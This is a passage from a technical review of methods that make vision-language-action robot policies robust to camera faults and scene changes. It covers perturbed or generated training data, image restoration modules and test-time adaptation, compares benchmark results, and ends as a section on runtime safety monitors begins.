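Altered images are easy to produce in a simulator. For the replayed demonstrations described earlier, Fei and colleagues collected 22,400 runs in changed scenes: 2,400 with distracting objects and 4,000 each with new backgrounds, lighting, camera positions, instructions and image faults. Filtering left more than 20,000 runs, and the team trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on this set for 100,000 steps. The table gives its success rates on LIBERO-Plus in percent. The last column shows how many points each factor adds to the total, given its share of the tasks.

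| Change | Before | After | Points added to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved camera | 55.6 | 92.8 | 5.9 |
| Image quality | 78.6 | 89.3 | 1.7 |
| Object layout | 68.7 | 77.6 | 1.4 |
| Starting pose of the arm | 21.7 | 30.3 | 1.3 |
| Instruction | 81.0 | 85.8 | 0.7 |
| Background | 91.0 | 93.9 | 0.3 |
| Lighting | 92.7 | 94.9 | 0.3 |
| Total | 67.9 | 79.5 | 11.6 |

Half of the gain comes from tasks with moved cameras. Tasks with changed lighting or backgrounds add almost nothing, because the policy already completed more than 90% of them.

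The benchmark is an easy test for this policy because the same software produced the training and test scenes and applied the same kinds of change to both. The textures and distracting objects don't overlap, but the training cameras are only 5 degrees from the test cameras, or about 9 centimetres for a camera one metre from the scene. When Li, Zhang and colleagues used other viewpoints, the same policy scored 65.2%, so it hasn't learned to work from every viewpoint. *AgenticRoboRL* (2026) sensibly lists it apart from policies that never trained on such scenes. Fei and colleagues report no control policy given the same amount of extra training on unaltered scenes, so longer training may explain part of the gain.

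### Generated images

Real recordings cannot be re-rendered with a detail changed, but a video generator can approximate the result. In *ReShoot* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model first describes the recorded scene and changes one detail of the description, such as the colour of a bowl. A video generator then redraws both camera views to match, following the outlines in the recorded frames so that the arm and the objects stay roughly where they were. The language model also rewrites the instruction, but the recorded actions stay the same.

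When trained on LIBERO with recorded images only, OpenVLA-OFT completed 96.9% of the ordinary tasks and 82.3% of a sample of LIBERO-Plus (an easier mix than the full benchmark). With half of the training images generated, it completed 96.5% and 85.5%. With generated images only, it dropped to 77.0% and 64.3%, so the recordings are still necessary.

The mixed version gained 22.5 points with moved cameras and 12.1 with image faults, although the generator had varied neither camera position nor image quality. It gained nothing under new lighting and lost most on reworded instructions. Kim and colleagues think that seeing the same movement with many appearances makes the policy depend less on surface details. The policy may also have learned to rely more on its wrist camera, which LIBERO-Plus never moves. Blacking out each camera in turn would help separate the two explanations, but Kim and colleagues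 didn't try it.

On a real arm, the policy learned from 43 demonstrations to fetch a red cube. It failed all 21 trials when asked for a blue cube placed beside a red one, but succeeded in nine after training with generated videos of blue cubes. Colour remains useful to the policy because the instruction changes along with the image, whereas random recolouring with a fixed instruction had made SmolVLA ignore hue. A policy on a second arm learned from 100 demonstrations with only black objects. It failed all 40 trials with other colours, but succeeded in 19 after training on recoloured copies of the demonstrations.

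*Augmentron* (Tandon, Doriwala and colleagues, 2026) generates a new table surface and surroundings once, rather than for every frame, then projects them into each camera's view and pastes the original robot and task objects back in. Processing half an hour of four-camera recordings took 28 minutes on eight H100 processors. RoboEngine, which generates a background for each frame, took more than eight hours.

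π0.5 was fine-tuned for three real tasks: placing a cup on a saucer, folding a towel, and putting a flower in a vase. The table gives success rates in percent, each from 150 trials.

| Training data | Steps | Familiar scene | Unfamiliar objects added | Steel table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | 30,000 | 66.7 | 18.0 | 50.7 |
| 1/2 Augmentron | 30,000 | 76.7 | 45.3 | 67.3 |
| 2/3 Augmentron | 30,000 | 68.0 | 50.7 | 58.7 |
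| 2/3 Augmentron | 45,000 | 71.3 | 66.0 | 60.7 |
| 1/2 RoboEngine | 45,000 | 57.3 | 53.3 | 41.3 |
| 1/2 masked noise | 45,000 | 68.7 | 52.0 | 48.0 |

Only the recipes in the first two rows used the same amount of data and the same training schedule. The gains between them with unfamiliar objects and on the steel table are too large to be explained by chance variation across trials, though each recipe was trained only once per task. A larger share of generated scenes helped with unfamiliar objects but not with the steel table.

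The most surprising result is in the last row, "masked noise", which crudely distorts everything except the robot and the task objects and uses no generated scenery. It did about as well as RoboEngine with unfamiliar objects and better in the other two conditions. Much of the benefit of generated backgrounds may therefore come from making the background an unreliable cue.

Generating views from new camera positions is harder because a generator that starts from a single image has to fill in whatever the camera didn't record, which limits how far the viewpoint can move. *InfiNoVA* (2026) partly avoids this problem by building a 3D model of the scene from several real cameras and rendering new views from it.

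### RobustVLA: training on the worst case

Guo and colleagues search for the perturbations that do the most damage instead of drawing them at random. Their method, RobustVLA, adds two terms to the ordinary loss. For π0, that is the flow-matching loss described earlier. If *v* is the direction the network outputs, *o* the images and instruction, *A* the recorded action chunk, *ε* the random noise and *x* = *τA* + (1 − *τ*)*ε* their mixture, then

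*L*_clean = ‖*v*(*x*, *o*) − (*A* − *ε*)‖²

One new term deals with errors in the actions. The program shifts the recorded actions by *δ* and looks for the shift that the network fits worst:

*L*_out = max over *δ* of ‖*v*(*x*′, *o*) − (*A* + *δ* − *ε*)‖², with *x*′ = *τ*(*A* + *δ*) + (1 − *τ*)*ε*

No number in *δ* may exceed 0.03, or 1.5% of the action range. The search uses gradient ascent, as in the pixel attacks described earlier. It starts from a random shift and takes three steps, each moving every number by 0.01 in the direction that increases the loss.

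The images stay the same while the actions shift, so the policy still gets no example of a gripper in the wrong place or of how to recover. That may be one reason the gain is much smaller for action noise than for image faults. Over five kinds of this noise, π0's average success rate rose from 44.5% to 53.3%.

The other term deals with the input. The program applies a perturbation *ω*, such as dead pixels or a reworded instruction, and keeps the recorded action as the target:

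*L*_in = ‖*v*(*x*, *ω*(*o*)) − (*A* − *ε*)‖²

This penalises the network for changing its output movement when only the input's appearance changes. The program also adds faint pixel noise, at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, found by the same gradient ascent. The full loss is *L*_clean + *L*_in + *L*_out.

To choose *ω* at each step, Guo and colleagues borrow a rule for the multi-armed bandit, a gambler who must find the best of several slot machines by playing them. The program picks the perturbation with the highest value of

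*r*ᵢ + √(ln *n* / *n*ᵢ)

Here *r*ᵢ is how much perturbation *i* raises the loss compared with clean input (on a standardised scale), *n* is the number of steps so far, and *n*ᵢ is how often the program has picked *i*. After 1,000 steps, a perturbation with 100 picks gets a bonus of 0.26 and one with 10 picks gets 0.83. The rule therefore favours harmful perturbations but keeps returning to neglected ones. (The last line of the published pseudocode has the sign reversed and would favour the mildest perturbation, which is presumably a slip.)

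The table shows LIBERO success rates in percent. BYOVLA is a rival method that edits distracting parts of the image before π0 receives it.

| Policy | Unperturbed | Six image faults | All 17 perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 96.0 | 62.6 | 62.6 |
| π0 trained on random perturbations | 94.8 | 69.9 | 61.8 |
| π0 with BYOVLA | 95.2 | 66.6 | 64.0 |
| RobustVLA without the bandit rule | 94.9 | 75.6 | 69.3 |
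| RobustVLA | 95.5 | 90.0 | 76.6 |

The 12.6-point gain in Guo and colleagues' abstract is over BYOVLA; the gain over plain π0 is 14.0 points. Random perturbations helped with image faults but made π0 worse overall, so the choice of perturbations seems to matter a great deal. Performance with dead pixels improved most, from 20.8% to 93.8%. On the older OpenVLA, the overall average rose from 34.4% to 47.6%.

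The RobustVLA study also fine-tuned policies for four tasks on a real FR5 arm, with 25 demonstrations per task. Every policy completed all unperturbed trials. With disturbed actions, images, surroundings or instructions, RobustVLA's success rate was 65.6 points above π0's. The comparison with 100 demonstrations covered only one task, picking up a blue bowl. On that task, π0 scored 37.5% with 25 demonstrations, 60.0% with 50 and 65.0% with 100, while RobustVLA scored 92.5%, 92.5% and 95.0%. Adding ordinary demonstrations therefore cut RobustVLA's lead on this task from 55 points to 30, a reduction of almost half.

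### STRONG-VLA: robustness first, then the task

Xie, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue in *STRONG-VLA* that mixing clean and perturbed data gives the network conflicting training signals, because clean images reward attention to fine detail and corrupted ones reward ignoring it. They therefore train in stages, with the same loss throughout.

The policy trains on corrupted instructions before corrupted images because the instruction determines what to look for. In both stages, the perturbations become more frequent and more severe. Severity ranges from 0 to 1. For noise and colour changes, it is ‖*I*′ − *I*‖/‖*I*‖, the size of the change relative to the original image *I*. For blocked views, it is the fraction of the image that is hidden, and for rotations and shifts, it is the movement divided by the largest movement allowed. The last stage uses only clean data to restore precision.

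The table gives average success rates on LIBERO before and after this training, in percent.

| Policy | Unperturbed | Image faults used in training | Image faults not used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 70.3 → 69.3 | 47.0 → 51.3 | 68.6 → 68.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.5 → 95.8 | 92.8 → 95.0 | 95.6 → 95.0 |
| π0 | 89.8 → 92.5 | 84.7 → 91.0 | 91.4 → 92.0 |

The method mainly helps policies handle corrupted instructions. OpenVLA's average rose from 47.1% to 68.1% on the kinds of corrupted instructions used in training, compared with a 4-point rise on corrupted images. Xie and colleagues conclude that robustness to untrained image faults remains limited, but their test provides little evidence either way because those faults (four kinds of time-varying noise) barely hurt the original policies.

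There is little evidence that training in separate stages helps with image faults. OpenVLA scored 51.3% on the trained image faults with stages and 51.1% when trained on everything at once. Without the final clean stage, the policy scored 45.0%, lower than before any of this training.

Xie and colleagues also measured whether clean and perturbed data push the network's parameters in the same direction, on a scale from 1 (same direction) through 0 (unrelated) to −1 (opposite). The original OpenVLA scored 0.09 for corrupted text and 0.51 for corrupted images. Clean and corrupted images mostly push the parameters the same way, so there is little conflict to resolve.

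Neither STRONG-VLA nor RobustVLA is better on every perturbation. On π0, STRONG-VLA scored 93.3% with colour changes and RobustVLA scored 69.5%, but with pixel noise STRONG-VLA scored 81.3% and RobustVLA 93.8%. The RobustVLA figures match those of Guo and colleagues to the decimal, so they were probably copied from that work, and small differences in set-up could affect the comparison.

On a real arm with two tasks, STRONG-VLA raised OpenVLA-OFT's successes under three image faults from 29 to 42 out of 60.

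### Costs and side effects

In simulation, all this training lowers performance on clean images only slightly. The losses above are at most 1 point for the finished methods, and *Seeing Realism from Simulation* (2026), which restyles simulated recordings with a video model, reports losses of 0.2 points for π0 and 0.5 for π0.5. Results on real robots are less consistent. STRONG-VLA fell from 8 to 6 successes out of 10 on one clean task, and the ReShoot policy fell from 14 to 10 out of 20 with its original red cube, though both drops could be due to chance. In the Augmentron experiment, clean performance improved.

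The larger drawback is computing time. According to its pseudocode, RobustVLA evaluates the loss about seven times per training step instead of once (one evaluation for the clean data and three for each gradient search). More search steps would make the training stronger, but it would also be slower and use more memory. The finished policy runs as fast as π0. For a single known change, such as a camera mounted in a new position, correcting the image features with one new demonstration per task takes far less computing time.

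Training on one set of perturbations does not guarantee robustness to others. RobustVLA's training didn't include external pushes on the arm, and the success rate under them rose only from 37.1% to 40.8%. The policy that Fei and colleagues trained still fails 70% of tasks with a new starting pose, which was also missing from its training data. ReShoot's gain with moved cameras shows that robustness can transfer, but nobody predicted that gain.

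A policy can also learn to ignore visual information it needs. RobustVLA, for example, trains π0 to make the same movement when the whole image shifts, by up to 15% of its width in the tests. As with the altered LIBERO scenes, a high score doesn't show whether the policy still locates the mug or just repeats the usual reach.

Blacking out cameras in training can similarly teach a policy to act without using the image. Demonstrations with objects in many different places would discourage this, because the correct movement would then depend on what the image shows. Leaving the pixels of the robot and the task objects unchanged, as Augmentron does, also helps, but it gives the policy no practice with blurred task objects.

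### Does broad pretraining explain π0.5?

π0.5 reaches 85.7% on LIBERO-Plus in the comparison by *ΔWAM*, more than the policy that Fei and colleagues trained on altered scenes. The obvious explanation is that π0.5 had already learned from many robots, rooms and cameras before anyone fine-tuned it on LIBERO.

Experiments with other policies support this. *TBD-VLA* (2026) compares one policy with and without large-scale pretraining. The policy averages 83.5% on LIBERO-Plus with pretraining and about 66% without. Most of the difference comes from moved cameras, where pretraining adds 58 percentage points, and image faults, where it adds 28. Under new lighting, the policy completes about 89% of tasks even without pretraining.

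*ZERITH V2.5* reports a larger effect. One pass through 10,000 hours of real-robot data raised its policy's score from 57.2% to 93.7% on LIBERO-Plus, but only from 94.7% to 99.0% on ordinary LIBERO. Each figure comes from a single training run, but a 36-point gain is hard to attribute to chance.

Pretraining and training on altered scenes also produce different strengths. The version of ABot-M0 that Ma and colleagues audited had no training on perturbed scenes and scored 80.0%, about the same as the 79.5% of Fei and colleagues' policy. ABot-M0 did much better with new starting poses (60.8% against 30.3%) and much worse with moved cameras (65.7% against 92.8%).

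Policies can also become more robust without broader training. *PICA-WAM* (2026) trains a policy to give the same output when a scene's appearance changes. Without large-scale robot pretraining, this policy averages 85.2%, compared with 51.5% for the one it builds on. *ΔWAM*'s own policy doesn't use such pretraining either. The order of training can also matter. With the same demonstrations and number of updates, *ZERITH V2.5* gained 18 to 19 points on LIBERO-Plus by spending the first tenth of training on video prediction alone.

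None of these experiments tests π0.5 without its pretraining. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) ranks Physical Intelligence's OpenPI first for robustness at 85.3%, but notes that the models it compares differ in data, size and much else, so a ranking can't show why one is more robust. Broad pretraining probably explains much of π0.5's robustness, especially to moved cameras.

Broad pretraining doesn't make the policy robust after every fine-tuning, though. Tandon and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5, which had the same pretraining, on 1,793 demonstrations from one set-up. A few unfamiliar objects on the table then cut its success rate from 66.7% to 18.0%.

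## Repairing images and adapting policies during operation

Training on degraded images happens before the robot starts work, when nobody can list every fault it will meet. Other methods act while the robot is running. Some change the image, for example with a restoration module, a separate network that tries to recover a clean picture before the policy receives it. Others change the policy itself, which is called test-time adaptation if it needs no new labelled data. FTM and FLA, the feature corrections for a moved camera, don't quite qualify as test-time adaptation because they need a new demonstration for each task.

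### Restoring the whole picture

Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues built the Corruption Restoration Transformer (CRT), which sits between the camera and an unchanged policy. The training data were pairs of images showing the same moment with and without a fault. To make them, the team ran existing policies in simulation with clean images and kept one successful rollout for each of LIBERO's ten long tasks and Meta-World's 50 tasks. They then used software to add faults to every frame, which gave 48,660 pairs. They trained a separate CRT for each benchmark.

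The training loss has three parts:

*L* = 10 *L*_pixel + 1 *L*_structure + 0.05 *L*_realism

*L*_pixel is the average absolute difference between the restored pixels and the clean ones. *L*_structure compares brightness, contrast and structure, and is zero for identical images. *L*_realism comes from a second network trained to distinguish restored images from real clean ones. It falls when that network classifies CRT's output as real. Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues added this term because pixel losses tend to produce blurry images, and controlling a gripper requires sharp edges in the image. They kept its weight low so that training would still favour the true content.

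The table gives success rates in percent with CRT, and in brackets the change in points compared with the same images unrepaired.

| Fault | π0.5, LIBERO | SmolVLA, LIBERO | SmolVLA, Meta-World |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89 (−1) | 33 (−10) | 47 (−11) |
| Gaussian noise | 79 (−8) | 4 (−9) | 34.6 (+7) |
| Black central square | 89 (+24) | 11 (−5) | 40.6 (+7.6) |
| Lines over 20% | 89 (+27) | 15 (+14) | 41.4 (+21.4) |
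| Lines over 50% | 87 (+85) | 3 (+3) | 32.2 (+11.6) |
| Water drops | 87 (+19) | 15 (+4) | 43.3 (+3.3) |

The most striking result is π0.5's recovery from 2% to 87% when black lines cover half of the image. The paper also lists π0.5's change from 87% to 79% under noise as a recovery, but this is a loss. If each figure comes from 100 rollouts, as the whole percentages suggest, the 8-point loss could be due to chance. But SmolVLA also lost 9 points under noise on the same tasks, so the LIBERO version of CRT probably handles noise badly. π0.5 tolerated the noise well without CRT, so CRT could lower its score much more than raise it.

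CRT also harms SmolVLA's performance when the camera is working properly. Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues think smaller policies are less robust to the slight differences between restored and real images. They suggest switching CRT on only when a fault is detected.

All of these tests are easy for CRT because it was trained on the same kinds of fault, at the same strengths, in the same tasks. It could do much worse with a cracked lens or in an unfamiliar kitchen, neither of which the experiments cover.

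### Choosing a repair for each frame

Removing blur and brightening a dark image are different tasks, and a robot may need both within a minute. *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations* therefore presents ACO-MoE, a restoration module with several specialised parts called experts, seven of them in the version for real robots.

A shared encoder condenses the image into features. A small network called the router averages these over the whole image and gives each expert a weight. During most of training, the module blends all the experts' repairs according to these weights, so the loss also trains the router. During operation, only the expert with the highest weight runs, which uses 8 million of the module's 26.8 million parameters.

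The router receives no fault labels, and the experts are not assigned to particular faults. The experts specialise because a blend that favours the right one comes closer to the clean image. Two small extra terms encourage the router to use all the experts and to choose clearly between them. On the robot, under synthetic faults, the router picked the same expert for the same fault in 11,687 of 11,688 decisions.

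Each expert outputs a correction Δ that the software adds to the damaged image *x*:

restored image = *x* + tanh(Δ)

Pixel values run from −1 to 1, and the software clips values outside that range. For a clean image, the ACO-MoE expert only has to output zero, while CRT has to rebuild the whole picture, which may be one reason CRT does more harm to clean images. ACO-MoE also had clean images in 10% of its training samples.

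ACO-MoE is called "agent-centric" because its version for simulated control tasks also removes the background. With a VLA policy, it restores the full image, because the policy was trained on full images.

In the real-robot test, π0.5 controlled a Piper arm with two cameras. The policy and ACO-MoE learned from the same 193 demonstrations, with seven synthetic faults added for ACO-MoE. The table gives successes out of the number of trials.

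| Condition | Cube in box, unrepaired | Cube in box, repaired | Cup on coaster, unrepaired | Cup on coaster, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 20/20 | 20/20 | 20/20 | 20/20 |
| Image darkened in software | 10/10 | 10/10 | 8/10 | 10/10 |
| Motion blur | 1/20 | 19/20 | 2/20 | 16/20 |
| Dark room with added noise | 0/20 | 18/20 | 0/20 | 15/20 |

These effects are large and far too consistent to be chance. The blur was also severe. By the paper's formula, it smeared each point over about 45 pixels of an image 224 pixels wide. But it was artificial, and the same software had produced the blur in ACO-MoE's training images. Real motion blur varies across the image, so it is harder to undo.

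The dark-room test is better evidence because the darkness was real. The average grey value of the front camera fell from about 128 to between 15 and 19, so automatic exposure evidently didn't correct the brightness. The noise was still synthetic, with a standard deviation of 12.5, nearly as large as the remaining signal. The software darkening left about 28% of the brightness and the dark room about 13%, which may explain why π0.5 coped with the software darkening but failed completely in the dark room.

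The logs also show that the unrepaired policy failed in different ways depending on the fault. Under the blur in the table, the gripper reached the object and opened and closed 4 to 13 times per run without a successful grasp. Under stronger blur, it never opened. In the dark room, the arm hardly approached the objects.

For that stronger blur, the developers trained another version, weighting errors on the gripper and task objects five times as heavily as errors elsewhere. With this version, the policy completed 19 of 20 cup trials, compared with none of 10 without repair. It completed 8 of 10 with an unweighted version of the same size, so the trials don't show whether the weighting helped.

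Many faults need no repair. At moderate strengths, the seven faults together shifted π0.5's predicted joint angles by an average of 0.63 degrees from its prediction for the clean image, about the same as the 0.65-degree difference between two runs on the same clean image with different random numbers. ACO-MoE reduced the shift to 0.24 degrees, but a smaller shift doesn't always mean a better movement. Under noise and low light, the repaired images gave predictions about 0.1 degrees further from the human demonstrations than the unrepaired images did.

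The tests with unfamiliar faults didn't involve a VLA policy. In simulated tasks such as making a stick figure walk, a controller with ACO-MoE kept 70% of its normal score under defocus blur and 97% under a new type of noise. The paper gives no scores for these faults without repair, so it's unclear how much ACO-MoE contributed.

### Painting over distractions

Even a sharp image can contain something irrelevant that disturbs the policy. *Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust* (Hancock, Ren and Majumdar, 2024) addresses this problem with BYOVLA ("bring your own VLA"), the image-editing method that RobustVLA outperformed.

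A vision-language model first lists the objects and background areas that have nothing to do with the task, and a second model outlines them in the image. The software then measures how much each region affects the policy. It blurs an object, or adds noise to a background area, and runs the policy again. If *a* is the original action and *ã* the action for the altered image, the sensitivity to region *r* is the average of

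‖*a* − *ã*‖

over the action chunk and several random samples, counting only the gripper's change of position. If the average exceeds 2 millimetres for an object or 1 millimetre for a background area, an image editor removes the object or recolours the area. It leaves the other regions alone.

Hancock and colleagues tested BYOVLA on a real arm in a toy kitchen. Octo, a small policy, put a carrot on a plate in 67% of trials without distractions. Adding five irrelevant objects sharply reduced its success rate, and BYOVLA restored it to the original level. Removing every irrelevant object from the image worked less well, probably because Octo had learned from cluttered scenes and the editing leaves traces. On another task, distractions cut OpenVLA's success rate from 100% to 60%, and BYOVLA raised it by 20 to 25 percentage points. The vision-language model often failed to detect pot lids on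 the stove, which may have limited the gain.

BYOVLA helps much less with camera faults. Guo and colleagues tested it with π0 on LIBERO. It raised π0's score by 22.3 points with dead pixels and 7.3 with noise, but lowered it by 7.5 with colour changes and 4.2 with shifted images. The average gain across their six image faults was 4.0 points. This is unsurprising, since such faults affect the whole image, including the objects that BYOVLA must not alter. With distracting objects, π0 already scored 93.1%, which left little room for improvement, and BYOVLA raised the score to 93.7%.

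It is also slow. In the kitchen tests, each round of outlining, probing and editing took about two seconds with Octo, and the vision-language model added up to three seconds at the start. Guo and colleagues found it 50.6 times slower than RobustVLA, which needs about 11 seconds per rollout. At that rate, it would take more than nine minutes per rollout.

Hancock and colleagues chose the irrelevant regions once, from the first image, and kept the scene still. If someone put a bowl on the table partway through the task, it would not be included in those regions.

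### Learning from the plan made before the fault

When a lamp goes out during a task, the policy has usually already planned actions that the robot has not yet executed. *Adapting Vision-Language-Action Models to Unknown Visual Disruptions During Execution* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2026) presents SALT, a method that uses these remaining actions as a training target.

In their simulated tests, SmolVLA plans 50 actions, and the robot executes eight before planning again. The other 42 cover the next 2.1 seconds at LIBERO's usual speed. The next chunk's first 42 actions cover the same 2.1 seconds. If the camera image turned blurry between the two plans, the old one still comes from a clean picture. SALT works as follows:

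1. At each new image, the policy computes a chunk as usual, and a gate compares the image features with those from the previous planning step.
2. If the features have changed unusually much, the gate opens and stays open until the end of the rollout.
3. While the gate is open, SALT adjusts the policy in five small training steps, so that its output for the current image moves closer to the unexecuted part of the previous chunk.
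4. The adjusted policy plans again from the same image. The robot executes the first eight actions, and the other 42 become the next target.
5. When the rollout ends, the policy returns to its original state.

The gate calculates the change *d*ᵢ in each image patch as 1 minus the cosine similarity between its old and new feature vectors, so *d*ᵢ is zero if the vectors point the same way. It then averages

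(*d*ᵢ − *m*ᵢ) / *s*ᵢ

over all patches, with each value limited to the range from 0 to 10. The typical change *m*ᵢ and its spread *s*ᵢ come from 20 normal rollouts. The threshold is 90% of the highest score in normal rollouts held out from that calculation, so some false alarms are built in.

Training uses the usual flow-matching loss but replaces the demonstrator's actions with the old plan and computes the loss only on the overlapping actions. SALT changes only 2,560 scaling factors in SmolVLA's action module, each by at most about 16%, which limits the damage from a bad target.

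Lee and colleagues tested SALT on LIBERO's long tasks, with faults that affected both cameras and began 30% to 70% of the way through. The table gives success rates in percent, each from 200 rollouts.

| Fault | SmolVLA | SmolVLA with SALT | GR00T N1.7 | GR00T N1.7 with SALT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.5 | 70.5 | 81.5 | 82.0 |
| Motion blur | 63.0 | 68.5 | 76.5 | 78.5 |
| Gaussian blur | 25.0 | 43.0 | 46.0 | 55.5 |
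| Zoom blur | 29.0 | 42.0 | 53.0 | 63.5 |
| Textured glass | 56.5 | 58.5 | 40.0 | 54.0 |
| Fog | 46.0 | 54.0 | 78.0 | 78.5 |
| Average of the five faults | 43.9 | 53.2 | 58.7 | 66.0 |

The old plan is a good target because it comes from the same rollout and applies to the same moment. Shifting it by four actions removed the whole gain, and so did using a plan from another rollout of the same task. With SmolVLA, SALT reached 53.2%, fairly close to the 56.9% from training towards the policy's prediction for a clean version of the current image, which a real robot wouldn't have.

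But the clean plan explains only part of the benefit. When Lee and colleagues skipped the first update, which uses a plan made just before the fault, SmolVLA still scored 48.9%, 5 points above the unadapted policy. Keeping successive plans consistent seems to help too. BID leaves the policy unchanged and chooses among 16 candidate chunks, partly by their consistency with the previous plan. It reached 63.1% with GR00T, a gain more than half as large as SALT's, but it takes about 24 times the normal planning time.

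SALT made almost no difference when the camera faults were present from the first image. SmolVLA averaged 32.5% without SALT and 32.9% with it, because there was no clean plan to learn from. When the faults began partway through the task, SALT helped more the earlier they started, adding 16.5 points for faults that began a tenth of the way through and 8.6 points for those that began three quarters of the way through.

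The gate detects faults unreliably. It opened in 26.5% of SmolVLA's rollouts with clean images, and with GR00T it missed most cases of motion blur and fog. The false alarms did little harm, since success with clean images barely changed. A fault that develops slowly may never open the gate, but SALT can also update at every planning step without the gate. With faults that developed over eight planning steps, updating at every step raised SmolVLA's average success rate from 37.6% to 46.0%. A frozen image also wouldn't open the gate, because its features don't change.

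On a real SO-101 arm, SALT raised the average progress score from 0.49 to 0.61, where 1 means a completed task. The four faults were blur and fog added in software, the room lights switched off, and a mesh over the overhead camera. Adding up the paper's counts over three tasks and these faults gives 21 complete successes in 240 trials without SALT and 47 with it. The robot still failed about four times out of five with SALT, but the tasks were hard even with clean images, where it succeeded in only half of the trials.

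### Learning from predicted images

Some policies predict what the camera will show a moment later and use that prediction to choose their actions. The image the camera then records can serve as a training target without anyone having to label it. T³VF, the method Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) present in *Test-Time Training for Visual Foresight Vision-Language-Action Models*, trains the policy during operation on the difference between the predicted and observed images.

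The tests of T³VF used a policy called Mantis, which predicts the image four steps ahead. T³VF collects four pairs of predicted and observed images, then makes one update that changes only a small set of learned input tokens used in the image prediction.

The observed image can differ greatly from the predicted one even when the prediction was sensible, for example if the gripper slips off a mug. Park and colleagues therefore sample five actions at each step and calculate how much they vary. They treat a prediction error as more likely to come from the visual side if the samples agree. T³VF uses an image pair only if the variation is among the lowest 30% of the last ten steps.

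The gains on LIBERO-Plus are small. Mantis improved from 39.8% to 40.3% when it had trained only on ordinary LIBERO, and from 49.3% to 52.1% when it had also trained on altered scenes. The paper describes the larger gain as 5%, which seems to be relative to the starting score, because the absolute gain is 2.8 percentage points. Without training on altered scenes, the score for degraded images fell from 45.9% to 44.8%.

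The filter contributes to the small gain from updating. In tests with new starting poses, Mantis scored 29.0% without updates, 29.8% with unfiltered updates, 28.6% with a fixed limit on the variation, and 31.8% with the full method. Rollouts took about 1.3 times as long as normal with filtering, compared with 1.7 times without it.

T³VF has a basic weakness with camera faults because its training target is the observed image. If the lens is greasy, T³VF trains the policy to predict smeared images. This may help the policy adapt to the new conditions, but the target doesn't specify where the mug is or what the arm should do. SALT's targets are actions, which may be one reason its gains are larger, although the two studies used different policies and tests.

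Another option is to adjust the action without changing the image or the policy. In *A Causality-aware Infer-diagnose-refine Framework for Test-time Modality Adaptation in VLA Models*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) run the policy once normally, once with a blank image and once with blank joint readings. When the image had little influence on the action, they increase that influence by 8% and add a small correction for the joint readings. In a simulated test with changed backgrounds, lighting and textures, this raised one policy's success rate from 72.6% to 78.9%. They didn't test faulty cameras, where giving the image more influence could make the movement worse.

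### Delay, prior knowledge and clean images

The table compares the costs of the five main methods. The last column gives success with clean images, without and with each method.

| Method | Added time | What it needs in advance | Clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRT | 10–50 ms per image | Examples of the faults, in familiar scenes | π0.5: 90% → 89%; SmolVLA on LIBERO: 43% → 33% |
| ACO-MoE | 1.3–2.6 ms for two images | Examples of the faults, in familiar scenes | 40/40 → 40/40 trials |
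| BYOVLA | About 2 s per edit | Models that can identify and outline irrelevant regions | π0: 96.0% → 95.2% |
| SALT | About 425 ms per update with SmolVLA | 20 normal rollouts and a clean start | SmolVLA: 71.5% → 70.5% |
| T³VF | About 30% more time per rollout | A policy that predicts images | – |

An arm moving at 25 centimetres per second travels less than a millimetre while ACO-MoE repairs two images and up to 12.5 millimetres while CRT repairs one. SALT makes the robot wait while SmolVLA plans, learns and plans again. With eight actions per chunk, the simulated arm would move for 0.4 seconds and then stand still for almost 0.6 seconds. Lee and colleagues timed this on an H200, a data-centre processor, so a small computer on the robot would probably take longer. As with late images, waiting works only if the scene is nearly still.

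A restorer suits predictable faults, such as oil mist settling on a camera, because operators can collect examples and train it in advance. SALT is better suited to sudden, unexpected faults because it needs no examples of them. No study here tested a restorer and SALT together. The restorer could plausibly handle familiar faults while SALT handles sudden ones, but their corrections could also interfere with each other.

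### Plausible but false repairs

An image restoration model can't recover what the camera didn't record. It fills the gaps with whatever was common in its training images, and the result may look realistic.

Suppose a black square hides a mug that stood on the left in 60% of the training scenes and on the right in the other 40%. If nothing else in the image shows where the mug is, a restorer trained on squared pixel errors would draw two faint mugs, with the left one stronger. A restorer trained on absolute errors, like CRT, would give each pixel its most common value. It would therefore draw one sharp mug on the left and an empty table on the right, and be wrong 40% of the time. A loss term that rewards realism would also favour one sharp mug over two faint ones.

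CRT's test with the black square probably involved this kind of guessing. π0.5 succeeded as often with the centre of the image restored as it did with repaired clean images, so the restored centre must have been good enough for the task. But CRT was trained on frames from the same ten tasks, so it had seen where the objects usually are. Moving the object behind the square to an unusual place would show whether CRT still draws it in its usual position. Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues didn't try this or measure how often a repair puts an object in the wrong place. The evaluation of ACO-MoE didn't include this measurement either.

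Average pixel error is a poor substitute for such a test. In ACO-MoE's cup trials with strong blur, the robot nearly always succeeded even though the restored gripper and cup still differed from the sharp front-camera image by about 26 of 255 brightness levels. Conversely, a restoration that shifts the cup's handle a centimetre to one side changes few pixels but could ruin the grasp.

BYOVLA creates a different danger because it deliberately removes real objects from the image. A glass beside the plate may be irrelevant to the instruction but still be in the arm's way. Hancock and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing distractions that didn't affect the required path. In a real kitchen, the software could paint over the glass, or a person's hand, and the policy would plan a movement through space that looks empty.

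SALT doesn't add false content to the image, but it can keep the policy on a plan that is no longer right. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that it can't correct for moved objects or changed goals. Its gate responds to any sudden change in the features, so if someone reaches into the camera's view, the gate could open and SALT would train the policy to continue as if the hand weren't there.

A false repair, like a frozen image, looks normal and could do more harm than a black image, though nobody has tested this directly. It would also be harder to detect, because the restorer has removed the visible signs of the fault. A safety monitor should receive the original image as well as the repaired one, and the robot should stop relying on repairs when too much of the original is missing.

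## Detecting unreliable input and stopping safely

A runtime monitor checks a policy as it runs and can slow, correct or stop it. The monitor only has to detect that the policy is going wrong, ideally before the gripper hits anything, which is easier than the policy's task of finding an object such as a mug.

### What a monitor can watch

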